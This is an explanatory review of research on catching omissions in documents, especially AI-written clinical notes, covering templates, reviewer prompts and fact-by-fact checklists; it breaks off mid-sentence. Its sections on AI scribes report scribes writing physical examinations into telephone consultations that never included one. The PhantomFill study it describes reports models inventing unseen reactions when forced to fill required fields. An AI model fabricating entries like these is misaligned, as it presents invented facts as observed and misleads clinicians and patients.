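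To test whether this works, researchers would need to count omissions separately and include some complete notes in the review. The main results at NASA, Bosch and the Brazilian universities were defects found and, in some cases, time spent. They do not show whether readers with a role also raised more false alarms, which could happen when a reviewer's task requires details the note was never supposed to contain.

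## Templates that give every required element a place

A required-element template has a labelled field for each item a document must include. The writer fills it in while producing the document, whereas a reviewer applies a checklist to the finished text. The same list of items can serve both purposes. For example, scientists can follow a reporting guideline when writing a paper, and a journal's editors can use the same guideline to check it.

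Suppose the clinic with the chest-infection note gave its AI scribe a form to fill in. The contents of the original note would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Cough for five days |
| Diagnosis | Chest infection |
| Drug allergies | |
| Current medicines | Simvastatin |
| Treatment | Clarithromycin for seven days |
| Date of follow-up call | |

Even a receptionist who never heard the call and has no medical training can see the two blanks. A reviewer can fill in the allergy from the recording, but only the doctor can supply the date of the follow-up call, because nobody named a day.

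The form doesn't help with the other two gaps. "Chest infection" fills the diagnosis field, so nothing shows that the doctor said "probably". The form has no field for the risk of taking clarithromycin with simvastatin, and even if the clinic added one for drug interactions, whoever filled it in would have to know about this interaction.

### Pathology reports with fixed fields

The clearest evidence that templates make documents more complete comes from pathology. After a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines it and reports the findings that doctors need to plan treatment. Pathologists traditionally wrote these reports as prose, but many now write synoptic reports, which have a fixed field for each required finding.

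*Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports* compared 1,148 narrative reports with 1,311 synoptic ones on cancers of the oesophagus or stomach in the Netherlands between 2012 and 2016. Of the narrative reports, 56.4 per cent were complete, compared with 97.0 per cent of the synoptic reports. Fifteen of the 21 standard items appeared significantly more often in synoptic reports. The formats were not assigned at random, so the pathologists who chose synoptic reporting may have been more careful anyway, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference in completeness.

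Some reporting systems store each answer in a database and can reject a report with a blank field. *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* tested colon and lung cancer templates without a database and still found 98 per cent completeness across the mandatory items. A labelled place for each item may therefore provide most of the benefit without enforcement. The researchers also thought blocking a report would often be unreasonable, because a pathologist sometimes cannot answer an item for a particular case.

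One optional item, "additional pathologic findings", appeared less often in the synoptic reports than in the narrative ones. The template included a note to report only relevant findings, and the researchers suspected that this note led pathologists to leave out changes without clinical significance.

### Mixed results in radiology

Radiologists can report only the abnormalities they notice, so a template may need to change where they look in an image. One study of neck CT scans found that a checklist-style template significantly reduced the number of missed findings other than fractures. The number of missed fractures did not change significantly. The researchers had expected this because trainee radiologists look for fractures on such scans anyway.

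*Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, by Johnson, Chen and colleagues, had the opposite result. It compared two groups of trainees reporting on brain scans from patients with suspected stroke. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the groups did equally well when both dictated free text. Four months later, one group switched to structured reporting software, and its reports were less accurate and less complete than those of the group that continued to dictate.

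AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* explains that the software offered every scored feature in drop-down menus and turned each choice into a standard sentence. Trainees still left things out, perhaps because an item inside a closed menu is much easier to miss than a blank field on the page. They were also using a new system, although they had training and technical support. Johnson graded all the reports herself, so the result depends on one person's judgement.

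Fields that already contain text may also hide gaps. A field prefilled with "normal" never looks empty, even if the radiologist has not checked that item. The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* includes a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues in which prepopulated templates did not by themselves change the error rate. But in a 2014 study, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that carefully constructed templates can help reduce errors.

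### Filled, correct and useful

Studies of templates often group three outcomes together as quality: whether each field has an entry, whether the entry is correct, and whether the reader makes a better decision. If the allergy field of the chest-infection form said "none known", the field would count as filled, but the entry would be false and could lead another doctor to prescribe penicillin.

A pilot study of brain tumour reports, *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, shows the difference between the first two outcomes. Twelve of the 17 tumour-related items were each missing from between 7 and 46 per cent of the free-text reports. The structured reports were more thorough, but they missed a benign tumour, an aneurysm and a small area of damage from a blocked blood vessel. The template had places for tumours, blood vessels and signs of restricted blood flow, and an expert reader had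 filled it in. Counting only the filled fields could have left all three errors undetected.

*The influence of structured reporting*, a study of head and neck ultrasound, scores completeness and accuracy separately. The completeness score, out of 37, measures whether a report mentions each expected body region and element, even if what it says about them is wrong.

Fewer studies test what readers do with a report. Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which Sistrom and colleagues gave 16 senior medical students radiology reports on 12 cases and asked multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers found no significant difference in speed, accuracy or efficiency between itemised and free-text reports. Sistrom said the experiment could have detected very small differences, but it measured how well students extracted facts, and doctors treating patients must do more than that.

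The strongest evidence of benefit to patients comes from I-PASS, a programme for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points, so both doctors can notice a gap while the one who knows the patient is still there. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that the programme's first use among trainee doctors was associated with 23 per cent fewer medical errors and 30 per cent fewer preventable adverse events. Hospitals introduced the template as part of a larger package, so these reductions cannot be credited to it alone.

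Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements they targeted had improved 18 months after the programme began, but they found no statistically significant change in readmissions or several complications. As with surgical checklists, a modest benefit would be hard to detect in these outcomes. The study supports I-PASS as a way to get information into a handover, but it doesn't show that patients did better as a result.

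### A sentence pattern for unwanted events

Some templates shape a single sentence instead of a whole document. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Mavin and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives writers of software requirements five sentence patterns. *PAGE* (2025) lists them as ubiquitous, event-driven, state-driven, optional, and unwanted. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021) explains that writers use "if" only for the system's response to an unwanted or exceptional condition.

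The library's requirements for reserved books could begin like this in EARS:

- When a reserved book comes back, the system shall email the member.
- If the member does not collect the book within three days, then the system shall …

To finish the second sentence, an analyst has to decide what happens to an uncollected book. But an analyst who hasn't thought of uncollected books won't start that sentence, and EARS has no blank to show that it is missing. A team could create one by adding a column for "if" sentences beside its "when" sentences and requiring every row to have either an entry or a reason for having none.

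The evidence that EARS exposes missing cases is weak. *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020) describes an aviation case study in which EARS made requirements easier to understand and reduced quality problems, particularly ambiguity. Clearer requirements don't show that the analysts thought of more unwanted events. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning* describes how engineers extended EARS for their own work. They credit its "mindset" more than its syntax, because the keywords prompted a lot of discussion about what each requirement was for. Such discussion could plausibly reveal a missing case, but the paper reports the engineers' experience without a comparison group.

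Measures of completeness can also miss the problem. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a review of such templates, describes an approach that judged requirements complete if they included their mandatory elements. By that measure, the library's first sentence is complete even if nobody writes the second.

### Examinations that never took place

When an AI system lacks the information to fill in a field, it may make up a plausible entry, whereas a person will often leave the field blank. The made-up entry replaces a visible omission with an error that looks like a complete answer.

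In Fox and colleagues' census of three AI scribes, two products wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

The census verified 42 findings of this kind from ten consultations. These amount to about 13 distinct errors, because several checks could report the same one. Fox and colleagues give no rate because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were remote.

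The scribes had often recorded patients' descriptions as clinicians' observations. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "rash" would find it and might accept the entry. A doctor who later read the note would probably give the rash more weight than a patient's description over the phone deserves. In a related error, a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's measurements, with an impossible value of 13.7°C.

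Doctors have noticed similar errors in everyday use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, some of whom reported fabricated or misrepresented examination findings. The survey does not show how common these errors are either.

The census didn't compare notes from the same product with and without an examination section, so it can't show whether that section of the standard clinical note is to blame. The scribes might have produced the same text because they were trained on notes of face-to-face consultations, or they might have misclassified a patient's description as a clinician's observation. Scribe A had no findings of this kind, but it received written transcripts while the other two received audio, so the difference could have come from the input.

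Scribe A's notes from 22 consultations left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. Because this happened with both of its templates, Fox and colleagues interpret it as a property of the product's note format, but the census did not test this explanation either.

### Forms that require an answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a form can cause a model to invent content. It gave thirteen models the same material and question and changed only the format of the answer. One set of examples consisted of social media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which the material did not show.

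Each model answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (usually refused the form) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always refused the form) |
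| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The result for GPT-5.5 is strong evidence that a form can cause invention, because only the form changed. The overall pattern is less clear, partly because eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in at least 82 per cent of their prose answers, which left little room for the form to increase the rate. The required form also couldn't be completed honestly, so a model had to either invent something or break the format. The Claude models differed greatly in which they did.

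The type of field mattered too. Another test used a customer support ticket for a call with no transcript. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it picked one without evidence in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. When the transcript was available, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

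Instructions often failed to stop models from inventing content. Usman told six models not to infer people's reactions and to state when the data were missing. When fields were required, these instructions made no difference for four of the six.

*PhantomFill* used artificial examples on two subjects and no medical records, although Usman expects medical records to produce the same behaviour. It is only weak evidence for blaming the telephone examinations on a template. An examination section usually holds free text, so it is more like the quotation field, where GPT-5.5 reported the gap, than the fixed list of moods.

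Some designers deliberately tell models to fill such gaps. Under the prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, a model that cannot fill a required field from the image should use the form's default value or, if there is none, the first permitted value on a fixed list. If an allergy field's list began with "none known", that rule would produce a dangerous false statement. For text fields, the usual placeholder is "#", which nobody is likely to mistake for a finding.

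### "Not stated in source" as a permitted value

Letting the model answer "not stated in source" can stop it from inventing entries, but this doesn't work with every model. In *PhantomFill*, a similar option reduced GPT-5.5's rate of invention from 100 per cent to zero, but most of the open-weight models ignored it. Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that forced them to follow the form but allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. They invented a reaction in every trial and used the option only for a less important field about how controversial the post was. Anyone adding this option therefore needs to test whether their model uses it.

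A model can also use such an option too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false reasoning questions that had definite answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points across three models, and the models chose "Unknown" for about a third of the questions. When the researchers asked that third again without the option, the models got about 66 per cent right. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the models could probably solve some, but not nearly all, of the questions they had declined.

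The same option had little effect on questions with four possible answers, and none of the questions involved extracting facts from a document. The experiment still shows a risk for the chest-infection note. A scribe that wrote "allergies: not stated" would be wrong, because the patient mentioned penicillin. The omission would also look like a careful answer.

The wording of the permitted values also needs care. "No allergies" means someone ruled them out, while "not stated" means the source doesn't mention them. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two models read hospital discharge summaries and answer 17 questions with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Each model was given three differently worded prompts. Median agreement between the prompts was moderate, at 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. Most of the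 disagreement disappeared when Murin combined "no" with "not documented", so it was mainly about whether something had been ruled out or just not mentioned. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show which prompt was right.

Reviewers should check "not stated" against the source like any other claim, but an automated check might not. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had models write notes from artificial consultations, and some notes included entries such as "Allergies: Not documented". They instructed their automated fact checker to treat such entries as always supported, so it would accept "not documented" even if the patient had named an allergy.

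A separate completeness check in the same system might catch the mistake. It lists the conversation's important facts under symptoms, findings, diagnoses, medications, procedures and vital signs, then looks for each one in the note. Allergies have no category, so the check would catch this omission only if the model listed the allergy under another heading. Fatehi and colleagues also attribute part of GPT-4.1's high completeness score to entries that marked information as absent from the transcript.

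A template is more useful if it distinguishes between kinds of gap. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of filling in forms from documents, distinguishes a field that the model explicitly marked as empty from one that it left out of its answer. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from summaries of cancer cases and has to quote the source for every value it enters. When it has no value to enter, it records whether the source doesn't mention the fact or the extraction failed. Quotations make invented values easier to catch, but they can't prove that the source omits a fact, so a reviewer still has to search the source to confirm "not stated".

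"Not stated" would be a correct entry for the follow-up date in the chest-infection note, but the receptionist still couldn't book the call. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that reads the transcript and draft note and asks the clinician the one question that would most improve the note. Its instructions allow it to ask nothing if the note is adequate. In this case, it could ask the doctor which day to book.

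## Prompts that tell reviewers to look for gaps

A template helps whoever is writing a document, while a completeness prompt tells the reviewer afterwards to look for what is missing. Some prompts give the reviewer almost nothing to go on, while others point to the gap itself. A reviewer of the chest-infection note might receive any of these:

| Form | Example | What the reviewer still has to do |
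|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Check whether anything is missing." | Think of what could be missing, then look for it |
| Named category | "Check for missing safety information." | Think of the items in that category, then look for them |
| Named item | "Does the note record the patient's drug allergies?" | Look for allergies in the note, and in the recording if the note has none |
| Highlighted gap | "The patient mentioned penicillin, but the note doesn't." | Decide whether the note needs it |

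Specific prompts leave reviewers less to think of themselves, but they haven't always worked better than general ones. Naming a category helped reviewers a great deal in one randomised experiment, while a list of ten named items made almost no difference in two randomised trials. Trained reviewers who had a similar list and no other task did much better than ordinary reviewers. The evidence for highlighting gaps and for labels such as "early draft" comes from studies run by companies or with them. The evidence for a general reminder comes mainly from laboratory problems.

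### A label on a polished draft

Rassin's general warning that something might be absent helped in the laboratory. Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, tested an even vaguer cue on a business document. It had 903 office workers each review one of three versions of a proposal for a self-help website that would reduce requests for IT support. The first version was unpolished. The second had the improved grammar, formatting and wording that AI editing produces. The third was the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

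The researchers planted two flaws in the proposal. It had no plan for getting employees to use the website, which is an omission because such a proposal needs one. It also measured success by website visits instead of the number of support requests, which is a poor choice but not an omission.

Reviewers of the polished draft were 22 per cent less likely to flag the missing plan than reviewers of the unpolished one, and 15 per cent less likely to flag the poor measure. Atlassian reports only these relative differences, not the underlying rates, so the 22 per cent could be a fall from 50 to 39 per cent or from 10 to 8. Reviewers spent 62 per cent longer on the polished draft, so they do not seem to have skimmed it.

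With the label, the share of reviewers who considered the draft close to final fell from 37 to 21 per cent, and reviewers were as willing to criticise it as they were the unpolished draft. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish, but it doesn't report how many reviewers of the labelled draft noticed the missing plan, so we don't know whether the label helped them find it. The request for feedback alone might also have made reviewers more willing to criticise. A clinic could print "draft" on every AI-written note, but readers might soon stop noticing it.

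### Asking developers to look for security problems

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of naming a category of problem from the effect of a checklist. The study asked 150 people, most of them with at least three years' experience as professional developers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code had two security flaws. When a database query failed, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

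The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another received a definition of a software vulnerability and a request to look for security problems. The other two received the same request and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 security questions, and the other's had only the 7 that applied to this code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

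| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61 per cent for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68 per cent.)

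Braz and colleagues' figures imply that 84 of the 117 reviewers given the request (72 per cent) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 reviewers without it (24 per cent). This threefold difference is a very large effect for one short instruction. The paper reports that the request made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but eight is the ratio of the odds.

Many reviewers could evidently recognise the flaws but didn't look for them unless asked to. One reviewer who missed the logged password had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability.

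The checklists helped little beyond the request itself. Some reviewers had found the flaws before they read the checklist, and others didn't know enough to answer its questions. One reviewer who missed the weak algorithm said, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable."

The experiment doesn't show that checklists are useless, though. Reviewers with the short list found the weak algorithm 7 percentage points more often than those with only the request. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. No group received a checklist without the request, so the experiment didn't test whether a list of security questions alone would direct attention to security. It also counted only the flaws reviewers found, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

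Both flaws were visible in the code, so the result is weaker evidence about omissions. A reviewer thinking about security may stop at a line that writes a password to a log, but nothing in the chest-infection note would lead a reviewer thinking about safety to look for allergies.

An earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), came closer to testing whether reviewers notice an omission, because its code didn't properly check users' input. The researchers told developers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to look again. Braz and colleagues report that a significant share then found it. But no group looked again without the warning, so a second reading alone might have been enough. The warned developers also knew there was a flaw to find, which someone reviewing an ordinary AI-written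 note doesn't know.

### Reminders to peer reviewers and authors

Medical journals have tested prompts that name specific items to check. The journals judge completeness by reporting guidelines, which list what a paper must contain. CONSORT covers randomised trials, SPIRIT covers the protocols for such trials, and ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. Under CONSORT, for example, a paper is incomplete if it doesn't explain how the researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments.

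Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with seven journals. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed the peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report poorly. The email briefly explained each item and asked reviewers to check for it and to request anything missing. The researchers then counted how many of the ten items each published article reported adequately:

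| Type of article | Articles | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. The reviewers also had gaps to find, since the published protocols still reported more than half of the items inadequately.

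Asking authors to complete a checklist did little better. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes the IICARus trial, which covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For half of the manuscripts, chosen at random, the journal asked authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which each item appeared.

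Trained assessors compared the 672 accepted papers with the guideline's 38 requirements. Meeting every requirement is a very demanding test, and no paper in either group did so, but the median paper met only 39.5 per cent of the relevant requirements with the checklist and 36.8 per cent without it. Only one requirement showed a significant improvement. With the checklist, 74.1 per cent of papers described how the animals were kept, including details such as lighting and food, compared with 52.1 per cent without it.

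Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could enter a page number for something that wasn't on the page. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 had a completed checklist, and their results were much the same as those for the whole group. Manuscripts also spent longer in the editorial office with the checklist, a median of nine days compared with six without it.

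### A short list and no other task

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) reports far better results with a similar set of items. The study recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never peer-reviewed a randomised trial. After online training, each checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. The tool divided eight areas of CONSORT into specific points, which the reviewer marked as reported or not. The reviewer also checked whether the main outcome had changed since the trial was registered. COBPeer then listed the missing points for the manuscript's authors.

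Pairs of systematic-review experts judged which CONSORT areas were incomplete. The early-career reviewers detected 86 per cent of these, compared with 20 per cent for the journals' usual reviewers, although each manuscript had an average of 2.5 usual reviewers. The early-career reviewers also wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the complete areas, compared with 23 per cent for the usual reviewers, who therefore flagged a slightly larger share of the complete areas than of the incomplete ones.

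This was not a randomised trial. The usual reviewers had many other things to assess, and nobody had specifically asked them to check these areas. The comparison shows what trained people can do with a short list and a single task, but not how much of the improvement came from the list.

Their accuracy also varied greatly from item to item. For trial registration, the early-career reviewers flagged 16 of the 18 incomplete manuscripts and only 5 of the 101 complete ones. For harms to patients, they flagged 69 of the 71 incomplete manuscripts but also 44 of the 48 complete ones, so a flag was almost useless to the editor. A reviewer can check registration by looking for a number, but needs more judgement to decide whether a paper reports harms fully. Differences in strictness probably contributed too, because COBPeer counted an area as incomplete if any point was missing, while the experts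 did so only if the gap would seriously hinder a systematic review.

### From a spotted gap to a corrected paper

A peer reviewer who spots a gap usually has to ask for the missing information, the editor has to pass on the request, and the author has to have the information and add it. Speich and colleagues measured only the result of this process, the published article. They suggest that unpaid reviewers may have been too busy for another task, or may have known the guidelines no better than the authors did. Some reviewers may not have noticed the email, and some authors may not have responded properly to reviewers' comments. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, examined the reviewers' reports from both trials to find out where the reminder had failed.

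Sometimes the author has little to add. For example, a team that never calculated how many animals it needed can only say that it didn't. In IICARus, 7.5 per cent of papers in the checklist group explained how the researchers had chosen the number of animals, compared with 3.5 per cent of the other papers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more forceful approach on 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For a random half, the lead researcher, who knew CONSORT well, checked eight items and wrote a specific request for each gap. In a sample request, the researcher asks authors to specify who didn't know which treatment each patient had received, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind", and gives an example to follow. The editor sent these requests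 with the decision letter.

After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for those that had the usual peer review. The adjusted difference was 1.43 items (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the 24 manuscripts were never revised because the journal rejected them, so the researchers had to estimate their scores. The trial is small, but Speich and colleagues cite another randomised trial in which an additional expert reviewer made papers more complete.

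Blanco and colleagues' trial can't separate the effects of the expert's knowledge, the specific requests and the editor's support. The editor's support probably matters, because authors who want to be published have to answer the decision letter. The checks took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which may be reasonable for a clinical trial report but is far too long for a routine clinical note.

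*Enhancing reporting through structure*, a study of templates for trial protocols, also concludes that involving guideline experts in peer review is among the most successful approaches. The other approach it favours is helping authors while they write, but the evidence for that is mixed. Speich and colleagues mention a 2016 trial in which a writing tool did not make authors' papers more complete.

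### Highlighting possible errors and omissions

The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested the most specific kind of prompt, highlighting that points out possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. According to Fortune (2024), 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output, and some of them saw the highlighting.

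Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes an experiment with three kinds of highlighting for AI output. Purple marked text that matched the user's request, company databases or public information. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the output showed anything in the request that the output had left out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds or none.

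The researchers concluded that two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. They led users to check the text more carefully for inaccuracies and omissions without slowing them down much. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, which the same researchers wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports that highlighting could improve accuracy without significantly increasing the time needed.

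It is hard to tell how much the blue list contributed, because Stackpole doesn't give separate detection rates for inaccuracies and omissions or say which two colours the middle group saw. Fortune calls the tool hypothetical, so the highlighting may have been more reliable than a working product's.

The blue list checks the output against the request, which limits the omissions it can reveal. If the clinic's instructions to its AI scribe mentioned allergies, a similar tool could show that the chest-infection note left them out. But it couldn't show that the patient had named penicillin, because that information is only in the recording. A tool that only matched words might even accept "allergies: not stated" as meeting the instruction.

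Participants who saw the highlighting were no more likely to report that it had made them more accurate. Gosline, who led the research at MIT, interprets this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to detect AI errors. Participants might also have answered this way if the benefit was too small to notice.

Gosline also recommends making people stop and think earlier, when they write the request. The experiment didn't test this, because it added highlighting only to finished output. The advice is still sensible for omissions, since the blue list can include only what the request mentions. For example, such a tool could flag a missing follow-up date only if the clinic had asked its scribe for one.

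## Lists drawn from the source and checked fact by fact

A list of facts drawn from the source can show when AI output leaves out facts that the user's request never mentioned, which the highlighting tool that Accenture tested cannot do. Clinicians have written such lists by hand to evaluate AI-written notes, and language models can now write the lists and check notes against them.

### From a telephone call to a set of checks

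To check the chest-infection note this way, a clinic could have a person or a model read the transcript of the call and list each fact separately, without seeing the note. Someone who has already read the note may list mainly what it covers, much as the students in the bicycle experiment listed attributes they had just read about.

The next step is to remove duplicates and anything the call doesn't support. If the patient said early on that he can't take penicillin and later that it gives him a rash, both remarks become one item, because otherwise a single omission would count twice. The reviewer then grades each item by how much omitting it could matter. Nobody opens the note until the items are graded. The checker then looks for each item and marks it present or absent.

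The result might look like this, with a remark about the patient's daughter added to the original example:

| Fact from the call | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for five days | Critical | Present |
| Penicillin gives the patient a rash | Critical | Absent |
| The patient takes simvastatin | Critical | Present |
| The doctor thinks a chest infection is probable | Supporting | Absent |
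| Clarithromycin for seven days | Critical | Present |
| The doctor will phone again | Supporting | Present |
| The patient's daughter persuaded him to ring | Peripheral | Absent |

A decision rule uses these marks to determine whether to flag the whole note. Under the rule "flag the note if any critical fact is absent", the missing penicillin reaction triggers a flag and the daughter's advice does not. The flag can name the missing fact and quote the patient, so the doctor can confirm the omission without rereading the transcript.

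The wording of the list affects what the reviewer catches. If the item on the diagnosis said only "chest infection", the reviewer would mark it present and not notice that the AI output had dropped "probably". A list drawn from the call also can't reveal the missing follow-up date or the drug interaction.

### Lists written by clinicians

In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) used this method to evaluate notes from an early language model. In a previous study, clinicians had listened to recordings of consultations and identified what each note lacked, but they often disagreed. Savkov and colleagues thought this was partly because the task gave them no standard way to divide a conversation into facts.

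In the new procedure, one clinician listened to each recording, listed every fact, and graded each one as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. The list included irrelevant facts so that the clinician didn't have to decide what belonged in a note. Other clinicians then compared the note with the list instead of the recording, and marked an item present only if the note reported it in full.

Three clinicians did this for 20 notes. Their agreement on which items were present was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the number of missing items was 0.969, but this figure is less informative, because two people can agree that a note lacks ten items without agreeing on which ten. The previous study also compared the number of missing items and found agreement of 0.374. Savkov and colleagues say the two studies are not directly comparable, because they used different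 consultations and numbers of evaluators. The three clinicians had also practised together and settled their disagreements before they began.

High agreement doesn't show that the clinicians found every omission. They all used the same list, so they would all overlook a fact missing from it. They listened to the recordings afterwards, but only to reconsider which statements in the note were correct.

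They agreed less about importance (0.522). Doctors who write lists may also disagree about it. In one example, two doctors listed the facts from the same practice consultation about a swollen elbow. One doctor graded the fact that the patient first noticed the problem in the shower as critical, and the other graded it as irrelevant.

A list for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to write. Savkov and colleagues also found that automatic scores agreed better with clinicians' judgements when the software compared notes with these lists instead of a clinician's own note. The hour may be worthwhile for researchers, who can reuse a list to compare AI systems on the same consultation, but a clinic that needs one note per consultation can't take that long to check each one. Later methods therefore gave the work to language models. One of the earliest, MED-OMIT,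 published in 2023, lists the facts in a medical conversation and weights each missing one by its importance.

### Asking a model what is missing

The list would be unnecessary if a model could reliably answer the open question "is anything missing?". *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find omissions under unusually easy conditions. It gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes. An ordinary file-comparison program could have found the missing lines.

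Each model received a score out of 100, which rose when it named missing lines and fell when it named lines that were still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the software changes. Three of the models also did the reverse task of finding inserted lines from Harry Potter. They scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the software changes. Their scores for finding deletions were about 57 points lower on average.

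Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to each other, because a deletion leaves no text to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores improved by 35.7 per cent on average. This fits their explanation, but markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help whatever the cause. A reviewer of a real note can't add markers without already knowing where the gaps are. All the models were available by mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

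Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared closed checks with listing. In one test, models received 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". When they judged one word at a time, Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 out of 1, with larger models doing better. When they had to list every word that fitted the rule, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48.

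Models reviewing answer keys also caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. In a comparison that subtracted false alarms on correct keys, net detection was 30 percentage points for extra items and 9 for omissions. The interval for omissions included zero.

These models mostly answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008 on tasks with a simple rule. No simple rule determines which remarks in a consultation matter, so reasoning may help less there.

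The results from Chen and colleagues give good reason to ask models closed questions, but they also suggest that writing the list is the harder part. A model extracting facts from a transcript can still leave some out, even though it has the words for each fact in front of it, unlike a model searching a note for gaps.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

Fox and colleagues compared the two approaches on clinical notes. They built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. The main evaluation used 495 pairs from 112 simulated or invented consultations.

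The team worked from transcripts because the clinicians' notes had many discrepancies. A model listed the facts in each transcript, further model calls audited the list, and the team used the list to repair the note. They tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves. The 27 of 30 lists that passed the audit captured 646 of 650 known facts.

Removing a fact from a note was difficult because about 32 per cent of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed verification. The others usually failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The 293 omission pairs in the main evaluation therefore consist of 150 complete removals, 86 that leave a fragment of the fact, and 57 that leave another full statement of it elsewhere in the note.

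Eight designs of language-model judge then read the notes and transcripts. They covered every combination of three choices:

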